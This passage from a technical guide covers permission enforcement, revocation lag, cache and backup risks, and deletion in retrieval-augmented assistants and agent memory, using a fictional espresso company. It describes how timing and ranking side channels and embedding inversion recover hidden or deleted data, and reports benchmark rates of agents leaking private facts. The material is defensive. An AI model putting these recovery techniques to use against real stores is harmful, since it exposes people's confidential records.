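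That reading fits the rule Namboothiri calls Authorization-First Retrieval, under which only entries the user has permission to see can be candidates. A filter that runs later breaks this rule even if it removes every forbidden entry before the prompt. The stricter rule matters when other software handles the candidates before the filter does. Many applications use a reranker, a second model that sorts the candidates by relevance. If another company runs the reranker and the filter comes after it, that company receives the salary document on every such search. The seven steps above avoid this by checking IDs before fetching any text.

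### What can still leak

Even if no forbidden text reaches the user, the results may reveal that it exists. If Ravi searches for "Ravi redundancy" and sees "3 results hidden", he could reasonably suspect that his redundancy is being discussed. The assistant should give the same reply when a document is forbidden as when it doesn't exist.

Response times and rankings can also reveal hidden data. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) studies databases that run a query over all the data and then remove forbidden results. To save time, PostgreSQL can look up matching rows before it applies row-level security. A query that matches a hidden row then takes slightly longer than one that matches nothing. An attacker can find an exact value by querying a range of values and repeatedly halving it, which takes about 20 correct yes-or-no answers for one number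 among a million. Espiritu and Cash combined such queries to reconstruct whole hidden rows.

They also attacked Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, two widely used text search systems. Keyword search scores usually depend on how common a word is across all the documents, including hidden ones. The scores therefore revealed words from hidden documents and, in some cases, enough short sequences to recover approximate text. Cosine similarity doesn't have this flaw, because it uses only the question and one entry, but many applications combine it with keyword search.

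A pre-filter may not fix the ranking problem if the search still calculates word frequencies from everyone's documents. Liu notes that preventing this would require separate statistics for each audience.

These attacks require many precise queries and accurate timings or scores. They are much harder for someone who can only chat with the support assistant, though less so if the assistant turns questions into database queries. The company can hide scores and totals and limit the number of queries per user. It can also put the salary document in a separate index, so that Ravi's searches never run over it.

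### How strong the evidence is

Liu and colleagues surveyed 118 studies and classified 26 as mainly measuring whether a system blocks access to restricted documents. Of these 26, 96% report an improvement, and attackers recovered protected information in only 4%. Liu and colleagues conclude that checking permissions late is much riskier than checking them early. They also warn that researchers almost always tested their own defences, which makes such uniform success less convincing.

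The size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline. Arceo and Narsing found leaks between tenants in 98% to 100% of their tests without any permission check, and none with attribute-based checks. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) used PostgreSQL with 50,000 documents. According to the survey, row-level security reduced leaks between tenants from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries.

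A rate of 0.2% is only two queries in 1,000, so a fall to zero could easily be chance. A better argument for row-level security is that it works even when a developer forgets the filter. Budigi and Sirigiri also found that queries limited to one tenant were 74% faster than before, so the protection didn't slow the search.

Filters that work from the meaning of a question are less reliable than a check on document IDs, which doesn't depend on how Ravi words his question. The survey covers a study of confidential company data in which recall fell to 74.35% when users didn't name the project they were asking about.

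### Permissions as relationships

Asking for the current permission is harder when access comes through several groups and folders. Google built Zanzibar to do this for services such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube, and described it in a 2019 paper. OpenFGA and SpiceDB follow its model. They store permissions as short records, which Auth0 describes as having the form (user, relation, object). For the salary document, the company might have these:

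| User | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Mei | Member | Administrators group |
| Members of the administrators group | Viewer | Pay folder |
| Pay folder | Parent | Salary document |
| Ravi | Viewer | Salary document |

When Mei asks about salaries, the system follows the document's link to its folder, finds that administrators may view the folder, and confirms that Mei is in that group. Ravi has a direct link to the document, and his access ends when Mei deletes the last row at 10:00, without any change to the chunks. Removing someone from the administrators group would also end their access to every file in the folder.

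Checking permission at every query gives the right answer only if the permission system has current data. If the documents are in Google Drive or SharePoint and the checks run against OpenFGA, the company has to copy the permissions into OpenFGA and keep them up to date, because the copy can fall behind the source.

### The new enemy problem

Even a permission system that owns its data may keep copies in several places to answer quickly, and some copies receive changes later than others. The Zanzibar paper calls the resulting danger the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Mei removes Ravi from the salary document at 10:00 and adds a list of planned redundancies to it at 10:02. At 10:05, a server that still has the permissions from 09:59 lets Ravi read the list, even though it was added after he lost access.

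Changes can also take effect in the wrong order. Mei might remove Ravi from a folder and then move a new file into it. If the server has a record of the move but not of his removal, it gives him access to the file.

Zanzibar handles this with a token that marks a point in the history of permission changes. When Mei saves the redundancies, the application asks for a token and stores it with the new version of the document. The application sends the token with later checks, and Zanzibar must use permissions at least as recent as that point. Mei removed Ravi before she saved the redundancies, so those permissions must include his removal. SpiceDB has similar tokens, and OpenFGA lets an application request more consistent data, but the answer is slower.

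A RAG system can store the token with each chunk. This protects text added after a removal, but not necessarily the old salaries. Their token dates from 09:00, so a server could treat its permissions from 09:59 as recent enough and still admit Ravi. For documents like these, the application should ask for the latest permissions, even if the check takes longer.

### Permission caches and answer caches

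Applications often save the result of a permission check for a few minutes to avoid repeating it. If the application saved "Ravi may read the salary document" at 09:58 for ten minutes, he could still read it at 10:05, even if his access had been revoked by then, because the saved result would not expire until 10:08.

A login token that lists the user's groups is also a permission cache. If Ravi received a one-hour token at 09:30 that listed him as an administrator, removing him from the group at 10:00 might have no effect until 10:30. The company can look up groups for each request, as in step 3, or use tokens that expire within minutes. It can also clear saved results whenever a permission changes, while keeping a short expiry time in case a notification gets lost.

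An answer cache can bypass the permission check. Some applications save answers and reuse them for similar questions to avoid calling the model again. Suppose Mei asks at 09:50 what the support manager earns, and the application saves the answer. At 10:05, Ravi asks nearly the same question. The application returns the saved answer without searching, so it never checks Ravi's permissions.

A separate answer cache for each user prevents Ravi from getting Mei's answer, but he can still get his own answer from before 10:00. Saving the IDs of the entries behind each answer, and checking the user's permission to read all of them before reusing it, is safer. A saved answer is a derived entry, so only people who may read every source should get it. The same applies to saved tool results, which Arceo and Narsing also list as a way for data to cross between tenants.

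The software that runs an LLM can also have a cache problem. It often saves the model's internal calculations for text that many prompts share, such as the developer's instructions. Zhang and colleagues interrupted the loading of this data for one tenant in vLLM, a widely used program for running LLMs. The cache index still listed the unfinished data as complete, so a second tenant's request used it. In all 10 runs, the model then produced a tool call that named the first tenant. The test didn't carry out the calls, and a tool that takes the tenant from the login session would have rejected them. But the prompts were correct, so checking the retrieved entries wouldn't have found this error.

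### When the permission system does not answer

If the file server is down at 10:05, the assistant can't check Ravi's access. It can either allow the request (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed). Failing open would let users read files they don't have permission to see during any outage, and an attacker might be able to cause an outage by overloading the permission system.

Missing labels have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues found that the filter worked when all the labels were present. When they removed 12.5% of the labels and let unlabelled documents through, the models again copied protected passages word for word in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases.

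Failing closed makes the assistant less available. If the search and the permission system each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both work together only

0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 99.8%

of the time. In a 30-day month, that doubles the expected downtime from about 43 minutes to 86. During that time, Ravi might be unable to find a repair note that he is allowed to read.

The assistant can still answer some questions during an outage. Under Liu's rule, a system that can't identify everyone in a conversation uses only public entries. The espresso company could do the same when permissions can't be checked, so that Ravi can still read the cleaning guide. If only the file server is down, the assistant can also keep using tickets, whose permissions come from another system. It should tell Ravi that some sources are unavailable, without naming the documents it left out. Otherwise, he might think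 an incomplete answer is complete and tell a customer that no repair note exists.

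## Updating the index when permissions change

A check at the file server keeps the salary document from Ravi, but the company still has to update the access lists copied into the index. If Mei shares a repair budget with him at 11:00, his searches will miss it until the loader refreshes the copied list. Outdated lists can also fill search results with files the user can no longer open. If Ravi has just lost access to a folder of repair files, a question about repairs may return 20 entries from that folder, all of which the live check then removes.

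Saved answers and summaries have to be handled separately because they hold the document's text under other IDs. Some products have no live check, so only the copied list keeps Ravi out. In those products, the speed of index updates determines the revocation lag, the time between when a permission is removed at its source and when retrieval reflects the removal.

### What each event requires

| Event | Work in the index | New embeddings |
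|---|---|---|
| Mei removes Ravi from the salary document | Change the copied ACL on its chunks | None |
| Ravi leaves the administrators group | Update the stored group membership; the chunks stay the same if they name the group | None |
| Mei moves a folder | Recalculate the ACL of every file that inherits from the folder | Usually none |
| Ravi leaves the company | Close his account, end his sessions, and decide who gets his private memories | None |
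| Someone edits a manual | Replace the changed chunks and rebuild summaries of them | Changed chunks only |
| Dana deletes a ticket | Remove its chunks, cached answers and summaries | None |
| The company adopts a new embedding model | Build a new index and copy the current ACLs into it | Every entry |

When a file's permissions change, its chunks need new metadata but not new embeddings, because the embedding model receives only the text. Embedding the same salary table again would cost money and produce the same vector. The exception is when the loader adds the folder's path to each chunk before embedding it. In that case, if Mei moves a file to another folder, the text of its chunks changes and so do their vectors.

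Adding a sentence to the first page of a manual may shift every later chunk boundary, so that no content hash matches and the loader has to embed the whole manual again. Splitting the text at headings limits the re-embedding to the edited section.

Switching to a new embedding model creates a different risk, because permissions can change while the new index is being built. Suppose the build takes two days, and the loader copies all the ACLs at the start. At 40 revocations a day, the new index will be missing 80 of them when the company switches over. The loader has to send permission changes to both indexes during the build, or copy the ACLs again before the switch.

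Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications, matches users to their permissions by email address. AWS's *Access Control Lists awareness enablement* warns that if a company reassigns a former employee's address, the new holder could match the old permissions. Using an account number that the company never reuses avoids this. Changing the login system can take even more work. According to Google Cloud's *Configure identity provider*, a company that changes its type of identity provider in Gemini Enterprise, Google's product for searching company data, has to delete its existing data stores and create them again.

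### How long a removed permission keeps working

The simplest way to refresh permissions is a periodic crawl, in which the loader reads the whole source again. Suppose the company crawls its files once a day and its employees withdraw 40 permissions a day, spread evenly. Each revocation waits half a day on average, so the number still unapplied at any moment averages

40 per day × 0.5 days = 20

There are almost none just after a crawl and nearly 40 just before the next one. The same calculation works for other methods:

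| Method | Average lag | Revocations unapplied at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| Daily crawl | 12 hours | 20 |
| Crawl every 3 hours | 90 minutes | 2.5 |
| Crawl every 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.4 |
| Events that take 2 minutes, none lost | 2 minutes | 0.06 |
| Events that take 2 minutes, 1% lost, with a daily crawl | 9 minutes | 0.3 |

These figures exclude crawl time, which depends on how many requests the source accepts. Google Cloud estimates that a sync making five requests a second retrieves 432,000 records a day. At that rate, a source with a million records takes more than two days to crawl, so it cannot be crawled daily.

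With event-driven updates, the loader processes each change soon after it happens. The source may send a notification, usually called a webhook, or the loader may request a list of recent changes every few minutes. DataRobot, which sells an AI platform, uses the second method, querying Google Drive and SharePoint for permission changes at regular intervals. Webhooks are simple but less widely available than one might expect. In July 2026, Microsoft was still developing webhook support for Copilot connectors, which bring data from other systems into Copilot, according to the roadmap entry *Improved content freshness using Copilot connectors with webhooks-led notifications* (2025).

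Relying on events alone is risky because a lost event leaves no trace. If the company loses 1% of its revocation events, 0.4 revocations a day, or about 146 a year, stay unapplied until someone changes the same file again. A daily crawl would find each one within a day. Most companies therefore need events to apply changes quickly and a crawl to catch any that the events miss.

A large folder can be slow even when its event arrives at once. Suppose Mei removes the support team from a folder of 50,000 documents with 12 chunks each. If every chunk has its own copied ACL, the loader has to make

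50,000 × 12 = 600,000

label updates. At 2,000 a second, this takes five minutes, during which some chunks have the new list and others the old one. If the application looks up permissions at query time through stored relationships, Mei's change deletes one record, the link between the support team and the folder, and no chunk changes at all.

### A safe order for each change

The company can close the five-minute gap by blocking access before it starts the updates:

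1. **Block.** The application adds the folder and the support team to a short list of blocked combinations, which it checks on every query. This is one write, however many chunks the folder contains.
2. **Update.** The loader changes the ACL on every chunk. It also clears saved answers and hides summaries that draw on the folder.
3. **Verify.** The loader counts the chunks that still have the old ACL version, which should be zero. It then searches as a support worker, who should get nothing from the folder, and as Mei, who should still get results.
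4. **Unblock.** The application removes the combination from the list.

If the loader crashes halfway, the block keeps the support team locked out, which is the safer failure. Clearing saved answers without a block would be unsafe, because a question asked before the chunks have changed could cause the old answer to be saved again.

A change that only grants access doesn't need a block, since the old labels are merely too strict. Step 3 may need repeating when a folder's permissions change. Gumloop, which makes software for building AI agents, warns that some file services apply a folder's new permissions to its documents gradually, so a sync that runs immediately may read some documents before their permissions have changed.

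The order in which the loader applies text and permission changes also matters. Suppose Mei deletes the salaries from a planning document and then shares it with everyone. If the loader applies the new ACL first, everyone can search the salaries until it updates the text. When access widens, the loader should therefore replace the text before it changes the ACL, and when access narrows, it should change the ACL before it adds text. If the database allows it, applying both changes as one version is simpler.

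### Late and lost events

Events can arrive in the wrong order. If Mei adds Ravi to a document's ACL in version 6 and removes him in version 7, a delayed copy of version 6 could give him access again. The loader should therefore ignore any ACL version lower than the one already stored.

The loader can cause the same error by itself:

| Time | Event | ACL on the chunks |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A long loading job reads the file and ACL version 6, which includes Ravi | Version 6 |
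| 10:01 | Mei removes Ravi, creating version 7 | Version 6 |
| 10:02 | An event updates the chunks | Version 7 |
| 10:05 | The loading job finishes and writes its chunks | Version 6 |

The database has to compare versions when it writes, because the loading job's copy was current when the job read the file but may be out of date by then. It is also safer for the permission-change event to contain only the document's ID. The loader then fetches the current ACL from the source, so a late or duplicate event does no harm.

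A record of each deletion needs to remain after the text is removed. If an event about an earlier edit arrives after Dana deletes a ticket, a loader that doesn't find the ticket in the index may create it again. Keeping the ticket's ID and time of deletion, without its text, lets the loader detect that the event is out of date.

A nightly reconciliation program catches whatever these rules miss by listing every item at the source and comparing it with the index. It looks for documents missing from the index, chunks whose document no longer exists, and ACLs that differ. Comparing version numbers may not be enough for the ACLs, because a change to a folder can change who may read a file without changing the file's version. The program should compare the effective list of readers, or a hash of it.

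The program also needs a limit on how many documents it can erase on its own. If a fault makes the file server return an empty list, the program could treat all 50,000 documents as deleted. It should hide the missing documents at once, but require a person's approval before erasing an unusually large number.

In September 2026, AWS added two functions to Bedrock for examining the permissions stored with an ingested document (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base adds APIs and console support*, 2026). AWS presents them mainly as a way to find out why a user can't see a document, but a reviewer can also use them to look for users who can still see one when they shouldn't.

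### Delays in current products

Documentation for Azure AI Search, Amazon Bedrock and Gemini Enterprise gives these delays for copied permissions:

| Product and source | After a document's ACL changes | After a group's membership changes | Live check at the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Search with SharePoint | Next successful indexer run, or a manual resync for inherited permissions | Looks up groups at query time | None with copied ACLs |
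| Bedrock with SharePoint | Next sync, though the live check usually obeys a removal within about two minutes | Next sync, with the same live check | Yes |
| Bedrock with Amazon S3 file storage | After reindexing | ACLs name individual users only | None |
| Gemini Enterprise, copied data | Next full sync, every 3 hours at most | Next identity sync, every 30 minutes at most | None described |

Azure AI Search fetches a user's groups when a query arrives, then matches them against ACLs it stored earlier, according to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)*. If a user leaves the administrators group, search results can reflect the change quickly, but a user removed from a single document keeps access until the indexer runs again. Microsoft acknowledges this delay as "a timing lag" in its notes on the feature.

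The current preview of Microsoft's SharePoint indexer, released in May 2026, detects permission changes on files that have their own permissions, but not changes that files inherit from a folder or site. To pick up inherited changes, someone has to request a resync of permissions and then run the indexer. Otherwise, Microsoft warns, "the index serves stale ACL data". In earlier previews, the indexer copied each item's ACL only when it first read the item, so later revocations didn't reach the index unless someone requested reindexing. For companies that need SharePoint's full permission rules, Microsoft recommends querying SharePoint directly instead.

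Bedrock combines copied ACLs with a live check for SharePoint, OneDrive, Google Drive and Confluence. *Document-level access controls*, AWS's guide for SharePoint, says a changed permission takes effect in about two minutes. That probably applies only to removals, since Ravi would still have to wait for the next sync to find the repair budget. The service also caches its own credentials for up to an hour, so a fix to a faulty setup can take that long to take effect.

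Bedrock can't check permissions live for S3, because S3 has no document permissions for it to crawl and the customer supplies the access lists in files. AWS lets the customer use either a single file that sets permissions for whole folders or a separate file for each document. A change to the single file requires reindexing everything in the affected folder, while separate files require reindexing only the documents that changed. The espresso company should probably use separate files for documents whose readers change often.

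Amazon Quick, a workplace assistant, also combines copied ACLs with live checks for Google Drive, according to AWS's *Amazon Quick now supports document-level access controls for Google Drive knowledge bases* (2026). AWS suggests Quick as an alternative to Amazon Q Business, which it closed to new customers on 31 July 2026 (AWS, *What is Amazon Q Business?*). Q Business updates its ACLs each time it crawls a source, so AWS advises customers to sync regularly.

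Gemini Enterprise runs an incremental sync every three hours by default, but it copies only new and changed items. It skips deletions and identity data, which Google defines as including permissions. If someone deletes a page from the source, the copy stays searchable until the next full sync, which some companies schedule only once a week. Pausing syncs to reduce load also keeps revocations from reaching the index. Google also offers federation, which avoids these delays by querying the source directly and storing no copy, though search quality may be lower.

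Microsoft's Copilot connectors had a similar gap until recently. They updated permissions only during the full crawl, which ran once a day by default for most connectors. The Microsoft roadmap entry *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025), marked as launched in October 2026, announces more frequent permission updates. Later steps can still cause delays. *Copilot Connector Permissions*, from the documentation for the document management system Therefore, gives a wait of three to six hours and attributes it to a limit in Microsoft's interface.

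Deletions may take longer to reach the index than permission changes. Microsoft acknowledges delays in detecting deleted items and encourages administrators to schedule an incremental or full crawl at intervals of less than 14 days. But according to another Microsoft page, written before the October change, incremental crawls leave deleted items in the index. A company that depends on prompt deletion should therefore schedule full crawls and delete a test document to check that it disappears from the index.

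### Moving entries between access groups

When a store keeps separate indexes for different roles, a permission change can leave an entry in the wrong index. VEDA, described earlier, groups entries into blocks by the exact set of roles that may read them. Han and colleagues outline how VEDA could handle permission changes without rebuilding everything, but they don't report testing this.

When a role loses access to an entry, the entry moves to the block for the remaining roles. The software changes only the indexes that hold the old block or the new one, but not both. In the espresso company's layout, the customers' index holds the public block and the staff index holds a copy of it. If Mei withdraws a cleaning guide from customers but not from employees, the guide moves from the public block to the staff block. The staff index already contains the guide, so the software only has to delete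 it from the customers' index.

Changing a whole role takes less work than changing a single entry. If the company abolishes a role for contractors, the software removes that role from every block's label and combines any blocks whose labels now match. The vectors stay where they are, and no graph needs rebuilding. Merging two departments works the same way.

The results stay correct, but the layout becomes less efficient as blocks grow, shrink or mix. Han and colleagues suggest reorganising a block only when its size or its share of forbidden entries passes a limit. Their method also relies on the index's ordinary deletion, which marks an entry as deleted without removing it.

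### What a soft delete leaves on disk

This kind of deletion is a soft delete, meaning that queries skip the entry but its data stays on disk. The database therefore doesn't have to repair the HNSW graph after every deletion.

In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) tested what an attacker could recover after deletion. They stored 5,000 Wikipedia passages in each of three systems and treated 500 as deleted. Their attacker can read the database's files, for example from a stolen backup, badly configured cloud storage or an administrator's account, which Dana couldn't do through the chat window.

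| System | What happened after deletion | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB | Queries returned nothing, but the index file still held all 500 vectors | Direct: the extracted vectors matched the originals |
| FAISS | The index type tested has no delete function, so all vectors remained | Direct, though any deletion has to happen in the application |
| Weaviate | Queries returned nothing, and disk use grew from 52.5 to 55.4 MB | Indirect: the file format prevented extraction |

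They then used Vec2Text, a model that reconstructs text from an embedding by repeatedly adjusting a guess until its embedding comes close to the target. On the passages from ChromaDB, the reconstructions scored 0.207 on ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the wording appears in the same order. Even a match this loose can include names. From 98 biographies of living people, the attack recovered 25.5% of personal names and 46.4% of places.

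On 1,000 invented patient records, it recovered 49.9% of surnames and 28% of diagnoses, but no dates of birth or record numbers. When Chakraborttii and colleagues ran the model on 200 vectors of random noise, it often produced a name, but never the surname of a patient in the test data, so the recovered surnames weren't lucky guesses. Other kinds of data were easier to identify. With deleted photographs of 158 people, a simple classifier named the right person 99% of the time.

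The attack did very badly on real clinical notes, with a ROUGE-L score below 0.01 on 100 intensive-care records from MIMIC-III. Chakraborttii and colleagues attribute this to the inversion model's training on ordinary prose rather than doctors' shorthand. Further training on medical text raised the score to 0.077, and a more thorough search for the best wording raised it to 0.232. But the last figure covers only the reconstructions they kept, so it isn't comparable with the score for all 100 records.

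The choice of embedding model also matters more than the paper suggests. The paper concludes that an attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim used, but its test only used three other models to compare the finished reconstructions with the originals. This shows that the meaning survived, not that the attack works on those models' embeddings. On embeddings from OpenAI, the score was only 0.020. A better inversion model could raise that score, and the deleted vectors will still be on disk when one appears.

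For the espresso company, the stored text is probably the more urgent concern. Many stores keep each chunk's text next to its vector, and an attacker who finds the text doesn't need to reconstruct it from the vector. A reviewer should check whether deletion erases both the text and the vector.

Vectors that are marked as deleted but left in the index (soft deletion) can also affect searches. In a test with FAISS, queries ran about 4% faster with true deletion than with soft deletion, and 95% of the result sets differed between the two. All the queries were very close to deleted entries, so results for ordinary queries would probably differ much less.

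### Destroying the key

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose a method called epoch key rotation, which gives each user a separate encryption key. When Dana asks for deletion, the software encrypts her vectors with her current key, destroys that key and creates a new one for anything she adds later. It also signs a record of the deletion for auditors. Encrypting 500 vectors took 2.5 milliseconds, and the attack then recovered nothing.

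The method works only if deleting the key really erases it. SQLite, a common small database, leaves a deleted row's contents in the file until something overwrites them, so a key stored there could survive as the vectors do. Chakraborttii and colleagues recommend keeping keys in separate hardware. The encrypted vectors also stay in the graph as noise. In the researchers' comparison, the share of correct results among the top ten fell to 90.4%, so the company still has to clean up the index periodically.

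The obvious alternative is to rebuild the index without the deleted entries. The paper rates this as no better than a soft delete because an attacker may have copied the file before the rebuild. That comparison is unfair, since a copy made before the encryption is just as readable, as the paper acknowledges elsewhere. The paper reports that inserting 100,000 vectors into a new index takes about half a minute, so a company with a small store could reasonably rebuild it every night if it also securely erases the old file.

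Chakraborttii and colleagues argue that soft deletion may conflict with the right to erasure in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They rely on European guidelines that deal with search engines, although the title the paper gives them suggests otherwise. A company that receives erasure requests needs legal advice on how thoroughly it must delete data.

### Backups

Encrypting vectors or rebuilding the index does not change backups that already exist. Those backups contain unencrypted vectors, because the search needs them unencrypted until they are deleted. Suppose the company rebuilds its index every Sunday and keeps backups for 30 days. If Dana deletes a ticket just after a rebuild, its vector stays in the live file for up to seven days, and the last backup that contains it expires 30 days after that. Her text may therefore survive for 37 days.

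The company can shorten this by keeping backups for less time. It can also encrypt each ticket's text with its own key from the start and store the keys elsewhere. Destroying a ticket's key then makes its text unreadable in every backup at once. Vectors are harder to encrypt this way because a search has to calculate with them.

Restoring a backup brings back deleted tickets and every permission withdrawn since the backup was made. The company should keep a log of deletions in a separate place, without the deleted text. After a restore, it should repeat the logged deletions and copy all the ACLs again before anyone can search.

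### Summaries whose source has gone

A summary can also stay in the index after its source is deleted or its permissions change, and the right response depends on which happened. If Mei removes Ravi's access to a document, its summaries are still accurate, and the system only has to recalculate who may read them. If Dana deletes her ticket, the summary of her broken grinder still contains her words. That summary disappears at once under the rule that a reader must have access to every parent, because nobody can access a deleted ticket. The nightly program can then write a new summary from Ravi's note and the manual. It shouldn't edit the old one, which may paraphrase Dana in several places.

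The program has to follow the whole chain of parent records, because a monthly report may draw on the grinder summary without listing Dana's ticket among its own parents. In *5W1H+Which*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose tracking such dependencies so that a change in a source triggers a new check of everything built on it, but they have not yet run any experiments. Their design also covers questions about the past. If Ravi asks what the salary document contained in January, when he still had access, the system has to apply today's permissions. Otherwise, he could get around Mei's removal of his access by asking about an earlier date.

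Replacing a fact in agent memory requires the same care. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (September 2026) examines memory systems that keep an old record beside its replacement. Each record has a text, a timestamp and a status, but the search ranks records by similarity alone, and the agent receives only the text. When the repair guide's descaling time changes from 40 minutes to 20, both versions are about equally similar to a question about descaling. Unless the application filters by status, the model may receive both with nothing to show which is current.

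One system in the study marks old records internally but doesn't expose the mark, so an application can't filter on it. However, the defaults may be safer than the study's title implies. Liu, Liu and colleagues point out that the study's expiry test on Mem0 overrode a retrieval setting, and that Mem0 normally withholds expired records. A builder can check whether a particular system still gives the model outdated facts by replacing one fact, asking about it, and reading the prompt that reaches the model.

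## Testing the controls and cleaning up after poisoning

Even a correct permission filter can't protect the salary document if an answer cache or a fetch by ID bypasses it. Acceptance tests, which a system has to pass before release, check the whole system. The espresso company should run them on a copy of its production system, with test accounts for Dana, Ravi and Mei, and repeat them whenever it changes the loader, the database or the memory software.

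### Six acceptance tests

Each test uses a marked entry, which is a harmless text containing an invented word that appears nowhere else. For example, the entry could be "the Orvelle grinder ships in a teal box". A program can then search for "Orvelle" in everything the model receives.

| Test | Setup | Action | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant's entry | Put a marked entry in another shop's store | As Mei, ask for it by name and by subject, and try to fetch it by ID | No context contains it |
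| Dana's entry in Mei's session | As Dana, file a marked ticket with a false refund rule, and have the assistant remember the same rule | As Mei, ask about refunds without a return | The memory never appears; the ticket may appear as a customer's claim, but the assistant doesn't state it as policy or act on it |
| Revoked access | Share a marked document with Ravi, then remove him | As Ravi, ask the same question at once, in the old chat and a new one, and again after each synchronisation | No context contains it after the removal, or after the agreed delay if the product has no live check |
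| Missing metadata | Write a marked entry to the database without an ACL | Ask about it as each user | The database rejects it, or nobody retrieves it |
| Permission service off | Block the connection to the service | As Ravi, ask about a public guide and a staff document | He gets only the guide, and the reply doesn't name the document |
| Mixed audiences | Summarise a marked staff note together with a marked administrators' document | Ask for the summary as Ravi and as Mei | Mei gets it and Ravi doesn't |

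Every test also needs a control in which a user with permission to read the entry requests it and receives it. Without this control, the test would pass even if the loader had silently failed to index the marked entry. The revocation test has to continue after the first clean result because a late loading job can restore an old ACL.

The missing-metadata test catches designs that fail open. In *MAP-Graph* (2026), a shared memory for teams of agents, a new entry inherits the intersection of its sources' permissions. If none of the sources has a recorded permission, every agent in the task may read the entry. That may suit a team working on one task, but in the espresso company it would let everyone read an unlabelled salary note.

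### Why the tests inspect the context

The context is everything the model receives in one call, including instructions, earlier conversation, retrieved entries and tool results. Liu points out that a model can answer acceptably even when its context contains a forbidden fact, so grading the answer can't detect the exposure.

Suppose a fault puts a forbidden entry into 10% of contexts, and the model repeats it in 5% of those. In 200 test questions, about 20 contexts would contain the entry, but on average only one answer would reveal it. The chance that no answer reveals it is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%.

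Searching answers for copied wording can miss even more. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, a guard against copied phrases eliminated long verbatim copying. An attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous replies, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts.

The test program should save the context just before each model call, including retries and calls to a backup model, reranker or summariser. Liu treats each retry or backup call as a new attempt that needs its own permission check.

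Mei has permission to read Dana's ticket, so checking the context isn't enough. The tester also has to check what the assistant says and which tools it calls.

### Measures and the rule of three

Three measures cover most of what the company needs to know:

- **Forbidden items per context** is the number of forbidden entries found, divided by the number of contexts. The share of contexts with at least one is also useful, because one query that returns 20 forbidden entries is a different fault from 20 queries that return one each.
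- **Permitted items missed** is the share of entries that the user may read and the answer needs, but that the context lacks. A store that returns nothing never leaks, so the first measure means little without this one.
- **Time to enforce revocation** is the revocation lag, up to the point where the entry stops appearing for good. The company should report the longest time as well as the average, since one slow server may be enough to expose a document.

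A test with no leaks doesn't prove that the leak rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no leak in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a leak, a rate of up to about 0.3% is still possible at 95% confidence. An assistant that answers 20,000 questions a month could then leak in 60 of them. Lowering the limit to 0.01% takes 30,000 clean trials.

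The trials also have to be independent. A thousand rewordings of one question from one user mostly repeat the same trial, so testers should vary the user, the source and the way the assistant fetches the entry. In Liu's audience experiment, the 200,000 clean contexts would give a limit of 0.0015% if they were all independent. But they came from 10,000 conversation histories, so a more cautious limit is 3 / 10,000, or 0.03%. Either limit applies only to questions like those tested, and an attacker will look for other kinds.

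### Leaks between users of shared agents

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) measured accidental leaks when a team of employees shares an agent system. The benchmark has 265 invented scenarios in areas such as IT, healthcare and public administration. In each one, the system has to make a decision for one user, such as who should do a job, using facts that different people hold. Every fact is labeled with whether the task needs it and which users may know it. The system can always complete the task without a violation.

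They tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, with strict privacy instructions and three arrangements of agents.

| Arrangement | Inappropriate facts used or shared (average) | Facts that reached the wrong user | Needed facts gathered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with everyone's data | 36.8% | 100% by definition | 91–99% |
| One agent per user, with a coordinator | 26.4% | 11–25% | 55–87% |
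| One agent per user, talking directly | 19.0% | 10–34% | 45–69% |

Dividing the data reduced leaks, but largely because the agents shared less of everything. Between 79.6% and 100% of runs failed, under a strict standard where one violation or one missed needed fact fails the whole run. The violation rates in the table are higher than single-run rates because they count a fact as leaked if it leaked in any of three runs.

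With GPT-5.6 Sol and agents that talked directly, adding a mix of private and shared memory raised the rate of facts exposed to the wrong user from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instructions. Under the strictest instructions, though, inappropriate facts in the agents' messages fell from 9.9% to 6.4%, partly because the agents sent fewer messages, so a reviewer who read only the messages would have wrongly concluded that memory improved privacy.

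Leakage also depended on the kind of fact. A single agent using GPT-5.6 Sol leaked 0.2% of personal facts that were irrelevant to the task, but 42.9% of facts that merely looked relevant. To make the test harder, marked entries should therefore resemble useful information, such as a note about grinder repairs rather than one about somebody's holiday.

Gupta and colleagues studied cooperative users and separate tasks, so their rates include neither attackers nor leaks from one task into a later one. *GateMem* (2026) follows longer histories, with 91 episodes of about 223 turns each in medical, office, education and household settings. Several people add facts, change permissions and ask the assistant to forget things, all in ordinary language. At 2,218 hidden checkpoints, the benchmark tests whether the assistant answers legitimate questions, withholds what the requester may not know, and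 treats deleted facts as gone. It combines the results as

score = U × (1 − A) × (1 − F)

where U is the share of legitimate questions answered correctly, A is the rate of access violations and F is the rate of forgetting failures. Refusing everything scores zero. These are the office results with GPT-5.4:

| Method | U | A | F | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% | 56.5% |
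| Similarity search | 74.0% | 29.8% | 9.5% | 47.0% |
| Search with the requester and access policy added | 76.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% | 57.0% |
| A-MEM | 79.2% | 31.0% | 11.7% | 48.3% |
| Mem0 | 40.3% | 16.4% | 14.4% | 28.8% |

The highest score for any model in any setting was 80.1%, for GPT-5.4 on medical episodes with the whole history. On these episodes, adding the policy to the search cut violations from 25.0% to 10.9%, but it also reduced correct answers from 64.8% to 37.1%.

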